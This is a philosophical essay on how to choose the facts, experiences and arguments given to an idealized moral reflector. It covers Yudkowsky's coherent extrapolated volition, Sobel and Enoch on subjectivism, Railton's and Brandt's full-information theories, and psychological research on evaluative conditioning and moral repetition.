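# Choosing the information and arguments an idealized moral reflector receives

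## Idealized reflection and the choice of its inputs

Idealized reflection is a hypothetical process in which a person works out their values with more knowledge, more time and clearer thinking than they have in real life. Philosophers use the idea to explain how people can be mistaken about what is good for them or what they ought to do. Some AI researchers use it to say what a very powerful AI system should try to bring about on people's behalf. The reflector is whoever undergoes the process, either the actual person or a model of them. The inputs are the facts, experiences, cases, arguments and theories that the reflector receives. Someone has to choose these inputs, and two reflectors who start out identical may reach different conclusions if they receive different ones.

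### What the idea is for

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), introduces his version of idealized reflection with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along, and "extrapolation" for the step from the Fred who guesses to a Fred who knows where the diamond is.

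That case is easy because the two Freds differ only in whether they know one fact. Yudkowsky then considers a harder one, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what code he would want a safe AI to run. To decide, Fred would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky grants that Freds whose histories branched apart would probably write different AIs, and he wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of them. Still, some of today's wishes carry over. Fred may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want a machine that covers the solar system in them.

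The proposal is that an advanced AI should begin from what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had grown up farther together. The AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where they don't. Knowing more covers the diamond example. Thinking faster covers cases where another week on a problem would lead a person to a plan they prefer. Being closer to the people we would like to be covers a different sort of error. For example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the decision, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Growing up together means that the reflector lives and argues with other people while reflecting, rather than deciding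 everything alone.

Yudkowsky's main reason for extrapolation is moral growth. People once treated slavery as normal, and later generations may well find something in present-day life just as appalling. Programmers who wrote their own principles into a powerful AI would lock in their moral mistakes too. Extrapolation is supposed to let people's better-informed selves object before that happens.

Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete in its own text, but its core survived in a later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, on Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which he contributed. In that version, the reflectors know everything the AI knows and can consider all the arguments. According to the entry, however, even a term like "know more" seems complicated and value-laden. AI researchers still refer to the proposal. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers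 should train AI for competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, not for people's aggregated preferences. They count the limits of coherent extrapolated volition among the objections they need to address.

### Evidence of value, or the source of it

Suppose the reflection is over and the reflector approves of something. There are two quite different views of what that approval amounts to.

On the evidential reading, there is a moral truth that doesn't depend on what anybody thinks, and a calm, well-informed reflector's approval is evidence of it because such a reflector is more likely than the rest of us to find it. On the constitutive reading, there is no such independent truth, and the approval itself makes the thing valuable for the person. The general form of this second view is idealizing subjectivism. It holds that something is valuable in itself, relative to a person, if and only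 if the person would have certain attitudes towards it (such as desiring or endorsing it) after some idealizing procedure, and that it is valuable because of those attitudes. Someone who believes in independent moral truth could accept everything except that last claim, reasoning that a reflector who knew all the facts would know the moral facts too.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, draws the same distinction between desires that merely "track" what is good for a person and desires that "ground" it.

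The choice of inputs is harder to justify on the constitutive reading, and the philosopher David Enoch explained why in a 2005 article that Sobel quotes at length. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to check the battery in their watch, since a working watch is more likely to show the right time. But if the watch made it noon by pointing to noon, there would be no point in changing the battery, because whatever the watch read would be correct. Enoch thinks that idealizing subjectivists are in this position. They want to improve the reflector before asking for a verdict, yet they deny that there is a right answer, independent of that verdict, that the improvement could help the reflector reach.

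A believer in moral truth can defend an input by arguing that it makes error less likely. This defence has a clear form, though it may be hard to test because nobody can look up the moral truth and compare. A subjectivist who wants the reflector to read one more book, or to skip it, can't argue this way, because the reflector's verdict depends on whether they read the book and no independent fact makes either verdict more accurate.

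Sobel answers that the subjectivist can aim instead at accuracy about what the options are like. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers clean the taster's palate between flavours, keep hunger constant and vary the order of the samples, so that something like a trace of toothpaste doesn't distort the result. The testers don't need a view about which flavour ought to win. They only want the taster to react to the ice cream as it really is. Similarly, Sobel argues, a desire that rests on a false picture of its object is not fully a desire for that object, so a subjectivist has a principled reason to correct the picture.

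Sobel's answer seems to meet Enoch's challenge for some inputs, but not obviously for others. It gives a good reason to supply facts and vivid experience, but much less reason to supply moral arguments. Nobody learns what an option would be like to live through from an argument that killing is no worse than letting die, so a subjectivist who wants such arguments among the inputs needs some further defence of them. Even for facts, the philosophers Sobel discusses require different amounts. Bernard Williams required only that the reflector have no false beliefs, while David Lewis required accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Enoch did not accept Sobel's answer and continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

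Another option is to let the person's own standards determine the inputs. Under Yudkowsky's 2004 formula, the AI should extrapolate people's wishes in the way that they wish it to. But he recognized that an AI cannot ask people how they want their wishes extrapolated until it has a working method of extrapolation, which the programmers have to supply. He left open whether different starting methods would lead to much the same place or to different stable end points, each approved by its own standards.

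The two readings also mix in practice. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* equates what is right for a person with the result of extrapolating that person's current mind. No one can run the full extrapolation, so any real attempt is an approximation, and its result is only evidence of what the full one would yield. An input such as a short summary could therefore be a poor choice for the full extrapolation but a sensible one for an approximation.

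### Reflective equilibrium

The political philosopher John Rawls described a more concrete procedure, which most moral philosophers now use in some form. It begins with considered judgments, which are moral judgments that a person makes in conditions that favour careful thought and holds with some confidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls's conditions are that the person is able to judge well (being reasonably well informed, for instance), is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose by the answer. The person then looks for general principles that account for these judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person may revise either. Reflective equilibrium is the state in which the person has adjusted the principles and judgments to each other so that they no longer conflict. Rawls distinguished a narrow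 version, which stays close to the person's initial judgments, from a wide version, which also considers rival principles and the arguments for them. The method has followers under both readings of idealized reflection. Some moral realists treat an equilibrium as evidence of objective moral truth, whereas Rawls called the method "a kind of psychology" that presupposes no such truths.

### Four choices about inputs

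"Give the reflector more information" sounds like one instruction, but whoever carries it out has to make at least four decisions.

The most familiar choice is which inputs to include. One could supply only facts or add arguments and theories, and one could also exclude some inputs. Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that people's extrapolated volition might refuse to follow certain cultural influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk TV show. Arbital's account of extrapolated volition separates valid arguments from those that merely change minds. Its extreme example of the second kind is a rotating spiral of pixels that works on the brain like a hack. The person's own standards are supposed to distinguish the two kinds, which is easy for the spiral but much harder for a moving speech.

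The same fact can also reach a reflector in different forms, such as a number, a story, a film or a first-hand experience. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in a passage that Sobel quotes, wanted the person to have a perfect forecast of the outcome, "emotional as well as intellectual", which a table of figures would probably not provide.

The order of the inputs may also matter. Ice cream testers shuffle their samples because one taste can affect the next, and one argument may similarly affect how the reflector judges the next. If it does, the process is path dependent, meaning that its outcome depends on the order of its steps.

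The last decision is how many inputs to supply. Rawls's ideal includes every principle to which a person might plausibly conform their judgments and all the relevant philosophical arguments, though Rawls doubted that anyone could reach it. Either a reflector with finite time and memory must stop partway, or a curator (whoever or whatever selects, condenses and arranges the inputs) must reduce the material to fit.

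### An illustration: eating meat

In an invented example, Marta thinks that eating meat is permissible. She also thinks that it is wrong to cause animals pain for no good reason, and she assumes that farm animals mostly live decent lives. Four copies of Marta then reflect, each with a different package of information and arguments.

(a) One copy gets statistics on how many animals the farms hold, how much space each animal has, how long it lives, and what share of the meat in shops comes from each kind of farm. She learns that her assumption was false for most of the meat she buys. She keeps her principle about pain but now concludes that meat from intensive farms is wrong and that meat from animals that lived well is fine.

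(b) Another copy watches an hour of vivid footage from the same kinds of farm and from a slaughterhouse. She learns few facts that were not in the tables, but after seeing a pig struggle she can no longer think of the killing as a detail. She decides that eating meat is wrong no matter how well the animal lived.

(c) The next copy reads the published arguments on both sides. She reads that an animal's pain matters as much as equal human pain, and that a painless death does little harm to an animal that makes no plans. She reads that one shopper's purchases change nothing on the farm, and then that each purchase has a small chance of changing a large order, so its average effect is the same as if it changed the order by its own amount. She finds a further reply to every reply, and after some months she has no verdict.

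(d) The remaining copy gets a two-page digest of the same literature, with one page for each side and a closing line stating that informed people disagree. She takes the disagreement to mean that she can go on thinking eating meat is permissible, and she is more confident than before because she has now looked into the question.

Each of these reactions is plausible, and nobody had to lie to Marta to produce it, but none is inevitable. Someone who grew up on a farm might watch the film unmoved, and a different digest of the same books might have turned Marta vegetarian. The tables and the film differ mostly in form, and the literature and the digest mostly in quantity, though the digest's author also had to decide which arguments to keep and which side to put first. Giving one copy all four packages would still leave the problem of order, since the arguments in defence of meat may sound like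 excuses after the film, and the film may look like manipulation after the arguments.

Three of the copies reached verdicts, all different. A believer in independent moral truth can say that at most one of the three is right and ask which package was most likely to lead Marta to the truth. Perhaps the film corrected a failure of imagination, or perhaps it overwhelmed her judgment. A subjectivist has to say which of the four copies speaks for Marta. Sobel's rationale favours the tables over the digest, and the film over the digest if the film is representative, but it helps little with the copy who read the philosophers.

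Arbital's account of extrapolated volition discusses nearly the same case. On that account, if a sufficiently intelligent and trustworthy AI tells you that after thinking for a while you wouldn't want to eat cows, you have learned something about whether eating cows is right. Marta could fairly ask what the AI gave its model of her to think about.

### The main answers

The simplest answer is to give the reflector full information, meaning every fact relevant to the choice or every fact there is. Richard Brandt held that the person must also represent the facts vividly and repeatedly, a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. In narrow reflective equilibrium, the reflector works mainly from their own judgments, while the wide version adds every rival principle and the arguments for it. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version after Rawls, gave a large role to background theories,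 such as theories of what a person is or of what morality does in a society. Alternatively, a curator could give the reflector summaries, or the reflector could choose what to read, perhaps with some screen against manipulation.

These positions rest partly on claims about how minds work, some of which psychologists and political scientists can test. They can study whether new facts and arguments change people's views at all, whether the order of presentation matters, and how much a limited mind can take in.

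## Giving the reflector all the facts

Full information seems to remove the need to choose what the reflector learns. If the reflector knows everything, no one can bias the result by leaving something out. But philosophers came to the idea because they wanted to explain how people can want things that are bad for them.

### From Sidgwick to Harsanyi

In the *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick argued that a lack of regret doesn't show that a choice was good for someone, because some choices change what people want. A man may come to prefer his lesser good to his greater one and live without regret as a "contented pig". To avoid this problem, Sidgwick wrote, one would have to say that a man's good on the whole is what he would desire now if he foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him. This is the desire he would have before any of those courses had changed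 him.

In 1952 Roderick Firth applied a similar idea to moral judgments. On his analysis, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The observer is disinterested, dispassionate, omniscient about the non-ethical facts, and "omnipercipient", meaning able to picture them all vividly at once. Firth left out the ethical facts because an observer who already knew which acts were wrong could not help explain what wrongness is.

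Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, objects that such an observer is too remote from human feeling. It is unclear how anyone could know its reactions or why anyone should be moved by them. Ben-Moshe prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator. People form the idea of this spectator by noticing that real bystanders misjudge them through ignorance or self-interest, and then imagining a bystander without those faults.

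In 1982, the economist John Harsanyi held that the preferences that count towards a person's welfare are those they would have if they "had all the relevant factual information" and were in the best state of mind for rational choice (quoted in Fumagalli 2025, *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*). He also wanted to exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. Evidently he didn't expect full information to remove them, and he may have been right.

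Even harmless informed preferences may have little to do with a person's own good. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, asks whether you would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest or give your career an important boost. A fully informed person might choose the forest without thinking that her own life would go better for it. If everything she preferred counted as her own good, she could never knowingly sacrifice her own good. Full information therefore doesn't settle which of the reflector's preferences to use, and the answer may depend on whether we are asking what is good for her or what she should value.

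### Railton's two selves

In *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton (2003) separates the person who is fully informed from the person whose good is in question. He begins with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, full knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and no faults in reasoning about means to ends. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position.

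Peter Railton holds that a person's good consists in "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he considered his present situation while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and free of cognitive error and lapses in instrumental rationality (the ability to choose means that suit one's ends).

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, his informed self, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make this worse, and that clear liquids would soon help, even with the homesickness. He would therefore want Lonnie to want clear liquids, whatever he wants to drink himself. *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) gives a case where the difference between what the informed self wants for himself and what he wants for the actual person matters more.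 An uneducated labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving hard theorems, but we can learn little from that love about what would be a good life for the labourer.

Railton thinks that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings, rather than Lonnie-Plus's wish, make the liquids good for Lonnie. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would have the wish. This puts Railton somewhere between the evidential and constitutive readings of idealized reflection. Lonnie-Plus's wish is a sign of Lonnie's interest, but we identify the facts that make up that interest by asking which ones Lonnie-Plus would base the wish on.

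Railton's best argument for the formula is that it addresses doubts people already have. Someone who wonders whether a thing they want is good for them usually suspects that they know too little about it, or that a few striking features have influenced them too much. Their doubt would ease if they learned that, with full information, they would still want their actual selves to want it, and would grow if they learned otherwise.

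### Why all the facts?

There are two separate justifications for full information, and they support different amounts of it.

The more familiar reason to give the reflector all the facts is that information prevents instrumental mistakes. Lonnie wants to feel better and is wrong about what will help. Correcting him leaves his aims alone, so hardly anyone would object. But this correction requires only facts about how to get what he already wants, and most people who appeal to idealized reflection also want it to revise a person's aims and settle conflicts between them.

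The other justification is that a reflector who has every fact has nothing left to learn. If the reflector had fewer facts, one more might have changed the verdict, and the person could fairly refuse to be bound by that verdict. Supplying every fact also means that nobody has to choose where to stop. This is the stronger justification because it supports supplying all the facts, not just the useful ones. It is strongest for those who deny that there are independent truths about value. Someone who believes in such truths will say that a reflector who knew every other fact might still lack the most important ones.

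Suppose a widower would rather not know whether his wife was faithful. Railton's distinction between a person's actual and informed selves helps here, because the informed self can know the answer and still want the widower not to find out. But the answer would affect the verdict on what is good for him, whether or not he would have wanted it to.

### Which facts are relevant

Harsanyi asked for the relevant facts, so the curator must again decide which facts are relevant. The tables about farms are relevant to Marta, the meat-eater in the earlier example, because she already thinks that animals' pain matters. Ben-Moshe's discussion of Smith includes a more disturbing case. A spectator in a slaveholding society might be well informed and impartial between "all concerned", yet take it for granted that only slaveholders are concerned. Fumagalli reports that the economists McQuillin and Sugden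 conclude from such difficulties that the concept of complete information is "inescapably normative".

One way to avoid selecting facts is to give the reflector all of them. But no human mind could hold them all, and a mind that could might have little in common with the person it was supposed to represent.

A better reply is that a fact is relevant if knowing it would change what the reflector wants. If full knowledge of how the slaves live would change what the slaveholder wants, he receives that knowledge, whatever his opinion about who is concerned. This deals with the worst cases of self-serving selection, but not with all the others. A detailed account of the mites and moulds in a good cheese might put someone off it for life, although it is hard to see how the account shows that the cheese isn't worth eating. Excluding it requires judging that disgust is the wrong response, which is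 again a view about what matters. The effect of a fact may also depend on what the reflector has already learned, in which case facts can't be judged relevant or irrelevant one at a time.

### When facts don't settle ends

According to the tradition that goes back to David Hume, people can use facts to work out how to get what they want, but not what to want for its own sake. If this is right, it is not obvious why knowing all the facts would make a difference.

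Railton illustrates the point with Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it suits him. The knave knows what justice is, sees how much it does for other people, and agrees that his own attitude is unjust. He just asks, "But what is that to me?" Another fact won't help, because he isn't missing any. Facts can also fail to settle a conflict within one person. A woman might want to look after her ageing father and also want a job abroad. Full information might resolve the conflict, for instance by showing that her father would hate to be looked after. If it doesn't, she knows exactly what she would lose with each choice but still has to decide how much each loss matters.

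Railton grants that reason doesn't force anyone to change their ends when they learn more. But he argues that people's desires often do respond to facts, even if the response is "merely psychological", and that a naturalistic theory of value should take such responses as its basic material. Later in Railton's example, Lonnie drinks the milk, feels worse, and buys some 7-Up because the sign looks familiar. By the next morning he is much better. After a few more trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, though he may never understand why. Railton calls this process the wants/interests mechanism. He thinks it is real but unreliable, and that people quite often go through life without discovering some of their most basic interests.

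The story makes it believable that information could change ends as well as means. But Lonnie has a bodily need and gets quick feedback about it, while the woman with the job offer gets no such feedback. Railton expects people to agree most in areas where trial and error works well. How far facts shift desires elsewhere is an empirical question that the argument for full information can't settle.

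A defender could also accept that some conflicts remain. If the woman is still torn when she knows everything, perhaps either choice would be good for her and there is nothing more to find out. Full information would still rule out the options that none of her aims support.

Showing that reason can criticize the ends themselves would be more ambitious. In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith offered an account of how it could. Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he rejects that account and looks for a more promising one in the metaphysics of agency, the study of what it is to be an agent.

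### Why correct desires at all?

Enoch's comparison of the reflector to a watch is part of a larger dilemma for subjectivists. According to Sobel's summary, Enoch thinks subjectivists have a natural reason to rely on people's actual desires, which are at least the people's own, but that doing so gives hopeless verdicts about what is good for those people. Idealized desires give better verdicts, but then the idealizing looks like an ad hoc fix. The better verdicts aren't enough to justify it, since one could construct many theories that deliver the same ones.

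Sobel's main answer to the charge that full information is a patch, added to get the answers a theorist likes, is that information makes desires respond to the options as they really are. He also finds the charge implausible. Critics often complain that nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want, so anyone rigging a theory would have chosen a standard that was easier to check.

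He then denies that actual desires start with an advantage over informed ones. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and yet love it once she tries it. When she hears this, she has no reason to feel that somebody else's taste is being forced on her. Travellers rely on much the same reasoning when they ask local people where to eat. In these cases the person's own liking connects her to the thing, even without a prior desire for it. Moreover, Enoch concedes that his argument has little force against theorists who openly offer a revised notion of value in place of the ordinary one, and Sobel counts Railton among them.

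I think Sobel has the stronger argument on whether correction needs an independent right answer. But his defence weakens the case for full information, because it treats a fact as relevant only if it helps the reflector grasp what an option would be like to live with, and a great many facts don't. Sobel mentions another rationale that would admit them. It holds that a person is more rational the more her desires reflect complete and accurate information, but he sets it aside as further from what subjectivists have had in mind. His own test also fits questions about a person's well-being better than questions about what to value in the wider world. For example, whether a donation saved a stranger's life may make no difference to how the donor's life feels. Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles in a subjectivist theory can be.

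### What an informed self could recommend

Shemmer raises a different problem. Even if someone could be fully informed, it is unclear how that self would decide what to want for the actual one. Its own desires are no guide, since an informed self who wants leisure for himself and hard work for his counterpart may just be spiteful. Requiring him to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means wanting the other person's good, which the theory is trying to define. Shemmer instead requires the informed self to have good reasons for what he recommends and to respect the actual self's autonomy. The procedure must also give a definite answer.

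He then tries out several readings of Railton's formula on a man who dislikes bitter lemonade and is about to drink a glass of it, thinking it is gin.

(a) The informed self simply wants the man to stop wanting the drink. But nothing the man knows gives him a reason to stop, so his change of mind would be inexplicable.

(b) The informed self imagines that the man knows everything the informed self knows. The two selves then become one, which defeats the purpose of separating them.

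(c) The informed self imagines that the man has heard what his informed self wants for him. The man can now change his mind for a reason, but the formula still contains no standard for what the informed self should recommend.

(d) The informed self recommends only what he could justify to the man, or to someone the man has reason to trust.

Shemmer thinks only (d) is coherent, and it severely limits the advice. The warning about the lemonade is fine, because somebody could check what is in the glass. But suppose the man has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his informed self has tried vanilla and prefers it. Vanilla isn't a means to anything the man already wants. Even if the informed self claimed that vanilla gives a kind of delight the man has enjoyed before, nobody could compare the two experiences. The informed self's tastes may also change over time, so they can't support a fixed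 recommendation. The informed self can therefore only give advice based on the man's own aims, or aims he should have, and on facts that other people can verify.

This conflicts with what most people would say about well-being. In another of Shemmer's cases, a man in the mood for an action film goes to a good Bond film and realizes while watching it that he wants something subtler. He would have enjoyed his evening more at a drama, but no information he could have had beforehand would have justified sending him to one. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either the theory or the intuition.

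I doubt the step from what the informed self could justify to what is good for the man. Shemmer's defence is that a full-information theorist has no independent notion of the man's good. But Railton can say that facts about the man make the drama better for him, whether or not anyone could convince him in time. Sobel's travellers are also a problem for Shemmer, since they reasonably take advice about dishes they have never tasted. Shemmer would answer that they already want pleasure, and that a theory of well-being shouldn't presuppose that notion. That may be a fair point about definitions, but it matters less to someone choosing inputs. For them, the argument matters because a reflector who learns from experience may reach conclusions that it can't justify to the person it represents, who would then have to take them on trust.

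### Informed, but not fully informed

In a recent paper in *Philosophy of Science*, Fumagalli defends a theory of welfare that does not require full information. On this theory, a person is well off to the extent that the world satisfies their informed preferences. These preferences rest on accurate information and careful judgment about the options, and they need to be reasonably consistent. How much information is enough may vary with the person and the choice. Fumagalli distinguishes this theory from one based on actual preferences and one based on ideal preferences, which the person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, and calls the ideal version untenable.

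Fumagalli answers five objections.

- **There is no perfectly rational agent hidden inside each of us.** Fumagalli replies that the theory doesn't need one. In an approach developed by the economists Bernheim and Rangel, one option is better for a person than another if they never choose the second when the first is available. If the choice depends on something like the layout of a menu, the question stays open unless the person has demonstrably misunderstood the options.
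- **Nobody can reconstruct people's informed preferences.** Often they can, according to Fumagalli, because inconsistencies are rarely so widespread that no consistent core remains. Researchers can also ask factual questions to see whether people understood a choice, or track their eyes to see whether they looked at all the options. Sometimes the result is only a range, such as the least and the most that someone would pay.
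- **Satisfying a preference doesn't make something good for a person, however well informed the preference is.** Fumagalli answers that there are disputed cases but many undisputed ones, and that rival theories have disputed cases of their own. Critics who treat preferences only as evidence of welfare still need a theory of welfare to tell them when the evidence is reliable.
- **"Preference" is ambiguous between a pattern of choice and a state of mind.** Fumagalli thinks that different purposes can justify different conceptions, so defenders don't have to settle on one.
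- **Economists should replace preferences with something more basic, such as desires or brain processes.** The proposed replacements have serious problems too, and very different brain processes can lead to equally good choices.

The replies to the first two objections are the most convincing because they describe methods that economists can use without imagining an omniscient person. The third reply is weaker. Fumagalli supports it by pointing out that well-informed preferences tend to serve people's goals better and that circular preferences expose people to guaranteed loss. These are good reasons to prefer informed choices to uninformed ones, but they don't show that satisfying the preference is what makes a life go well. Fumagalli also acknowledges that reconstructing informed preferences typically depends on evaluative assumptions about welfare. Because the standard of "enough" information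 varies from case to case, somebody has to make those assumptions when deciding what the reflector needs to know.

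## Brandt's test: facts represented vividly and repeatedly

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American moral philosopher Richard Brandt tried to avoid such evaluative assumptions by criticizing people's desires using only facts and logic. He also specified how the facts should reach the reflector, which most defenders of full information leave vague. He called the procedure cognitive psychotherapy and based it on claims about learning that psychologists have continued to test.

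### The procedure

Brandt defined cognitive psychotherapy as confronting a desire with relevant information, represented repeatedly, in an "ideally vivid" way, and at an appropriate time.

Brandt's test requires only available information, not omniscience. That information consists of what the science of the person's own day accepts, anything else that public evidence supports (including other people's reports about themselves), and the principles of logic. A desire to smoke could therefore have been rational for a smoker in 1900 but not for one in 1980 with the same temperament.

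Brandt counts information as relevant to a desire if thinking about it would change the desire, and the change would come from what the thought is about. The second condition excludes thoughts that would weaken a desire whatever its object was. Without it, the multiplication table could count as relevant to wanting a martini, because someone who recited it whenever he wanted one might well stop wanting martinis, even though arithmetic doesn't show anything wrong with them.

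To represent a fact vividly is to hold it at the centre of attention, in detail and without doubting it. Repetition is necessary because a single thought seldom changes a habitual desire, and timing matters because the thought has to occur when it can become associated with that desire. In an example from *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a twenty-year-old knows that at sixty she will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but sixty is too far away for her to worry about. A leaflet in a waiting room may have no effect on her. Under Brandt's procedure, she would repeatedly picture the hospital bed just when she feels like a cigarette.

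Brandt also ruled out the "prestige of someone", evaluative language, rewards and punishments from outside, and artificially induced states such as relaxation, in a passage Sennett quotes in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*. Real therapists use all of these, but Brandt worried that each could bring somebody's values into the process. A therapist who paid a smoker for every day without a cigarette, or who called smoking disgusting, might well cure her, but we would learn nothing about how the facts alone would affect her desire. A curator following Brandt's rules could show Marta, the meat-eater from the earlier example, the film of the slaughterhouse, but not with a narrator who calls it cruel.

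Brandt defined a desire as rational if it would survive this process or be produced by it, and irrational if the process would extinguish it. He applied the definition to intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. He then proposed replacing "good" with "rationally desired" wherever philosophers had used "good" to make a point worth keeping. He hoped in this way to "step outside our own tradition" (quoted in Weissbord, *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*), which he thought the search for reflective equilibrium could never do.

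### Four kinds of mistaken desire

Brandt described four ways in which people acquire desires that the facts would probably remove.

Some desires depend on a false belief. Suppose a woman trained as a doctor because she thought it would make her mother proud, and over the years came to want the work for its own sake. In fact, her mother never cared. Her wish to practise medicine was a mistake if dwelling on this fact would make her lose it, but not if she would want to be a doctor anyway.

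Other desires and aversions come from what Brandt called artificial arousal by culture. Parents, teachers and advertisers attach praise or disgust to things a child has never tried. A boy who hears his relatives sneer at manual work may grow up dreading being a carpenter, although he would have loved it. His experience of carpentry could not have produced that dread.

People also generalize from untypical cases. A girl bitten by one bad-tempered dog may dislike every dog she meets afterwards. Thinking vividly about the many friendly dogs should narrow her dislike to the bad-tempered ones.

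Finally, early deprivation can exaggerate a desire. A man who went hungry as a child may pile up savings long after he has more than he could spend. Wanting some security is reasonable, so here the facts should reduce the desire without removing it.

The second kind is the most troublesome, because people acquire nearly all their moral concerns from other people's praise and disgust. Children learn to hate cruelty much as the boy learned to dread carpentry. Brandt could answer that only failing the test discredits a desire, whatever its origin. But then a great deal depends on whether the test removes the boy's dread without also removing the hatred of cruelty.

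### Do learned likings fade?

Brandt expected vivid, repeated thought about the facts to weaken some likes and dislikes. He relied on the learning theory of his time, which held that people come to like or dislike a thing by experiencing it together with something pleasant or unpleasant, and that the response then spreads to similar things. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes cognitive psychotherapy as an attempt to modify childhood associations that people learned in these two ways. If someone keeps thinking of the object and nothing pleasant or unpleasant follows, the response should weaken, which psychologists call extinction. For example, a would-be carpenter pictures himself planing a board, nobody sneers, and after enough repetitions his dread of the work goes away.

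The closest laboratory counterpart is evaluative conditioning, a change in how much people like something after seeing it paired with something they already like or dislike. The effect is well established. Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010) combined 214 studies in *Evaluative conditioning in humans* and found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations, which is moderate by the usual convention.

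It is less clear whether these likings extinguish. Baeyens, Crombez and colleagues (1988), in *Once in Contact Always in Contact*, found that showing people the object alone left their acquired likings unchanged, and that these likings persisted two months later. If this were generally true, Brandt's procedure could hardly work as he described it. Hofmann and colleagues' larger body of evidence is more favorable to Brandt, because the effects were weaker after extinction than immediately after learning.

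In a typical extinction experiment, participants stop expecting the pleasant or unpleasant thing to follow the object, but they go on liking or disliking the object itself. *A Memory-Based Judgment Account of Expectancy-Liking Dissociations in Evaluative Conditioning* (2019) attributes this gap to how people answer the two questions. They normally say how much they like a thing based on their whole history with it, but say what they expect next based on recent events. In three experiments, the gap disappeared when participants reported their momentary feelings. This supports Brandt's view because it suggests that likings can change with new experience.

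*Testing the judgment-related account for the extinction of Evaluative Conditioning* is less encouraging. Its two experiments, with 2,181 participants, included the Implicit Association Test, which infers people's likings from how quickly they sort words and pictures. Participants' reported likings weakened if they had rated some stimuli before the extinction phase, even stimuli unrelated to it, but the indirect measure showed no sign of extinction. Gawronski, Gast and De Houwer (2015), in *Is Evaluative Conditioning Really Resistant to Extinction*, also reported that judgments changed without changes in the underlying evaluations. So after weeks of vivid reflection, a reflector might sincerely report that he no longer wants something and still feel drawn to it when he isn't thinking about the question. Brandt's definition doesn't make clear whether that desire has survived.

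The results are also mixed when people acquire a liking through their own actions. *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* reports seven experiments with four versions of extinction. The procedures changed people's evaluations in some experiments but not in others, and in a few cases strengthened the likings participants had learned by acting.

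Much of what Brandt had in mind is counterconditioning rather than extinction. The smoker who pictures a hospital bed is pairing cigarettes with something horrible rather than thinking of them alone. In *Retroactive interference*, Jozefowiez, Berruti and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods. Students watched a rapid stream of letters and symbols, some of which appeared together with a pleasant or an unpleasant picture. Afterwards a symbol appeared alone, with a picture of the opposite kind, or not at all. In the two experiments that measured liking, pairing the symbol with the opposite kind of picture reduced the acquired liking or dislike more than showing it alone did, but the difference was small, at about 0.2 standard deviations.

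This gives Brandt some support, since facts about what a thing leads to should affect our feelings about it more than merely thinking about it would. It also shows how much he relies on the requirement that the facts be true and relevant. The students' feelings about a symbol changed because of a picture that had no real connection with it. Conditioning works whether or not the association is accurate, so it can't be what makes the result rational.

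Jozefowiez and colleagues note that neither procedure seems to erase the original association. An extinguished response can return with time, in a different place, or after the person meets the original pleasant or unpleasant thing again. Our smoker may lose her craving in the quiet room where she reflects and feel it again at a party. Many cravings will count as rational if the test requires them to disappear for good, but if vanishing for an afternoon is enough, a great many ordinary desires will probably count as irrational.

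Symbols on a screen are very different from a person's ambitions, and no experiment has put anyone through ideal cognitive psychotherapy. Still, Brandt chose to base his theory on experimental psychology, and the experiments support the claim that learned likings often weaken somewhat, under conditions that nobody fully understands.

### Repetition and anger

Repetition can also make people judge a wrong less severely, which Brandt should have worried about. Effron's *The Moral Repetition Effect* (2022) found this when people repeatedly encountered an identical description of a wrong, in seven experiments (six preregistered) with 3,301 participants and 73,265 ratings.

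Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, looked for the same effect in daily life. They sent 607 American adults text messages with headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, the participants rated the wrongs they had read about as less unethical than new ones, and were more inclined to believe the repeated headlines. Reduced anger seems to explain the milder moral judgments. Repeated headlines made people less angry, and according to Vanderbilt University (2023), where two of the researchers worked, the less anger participants felt, the milder their judgments were.

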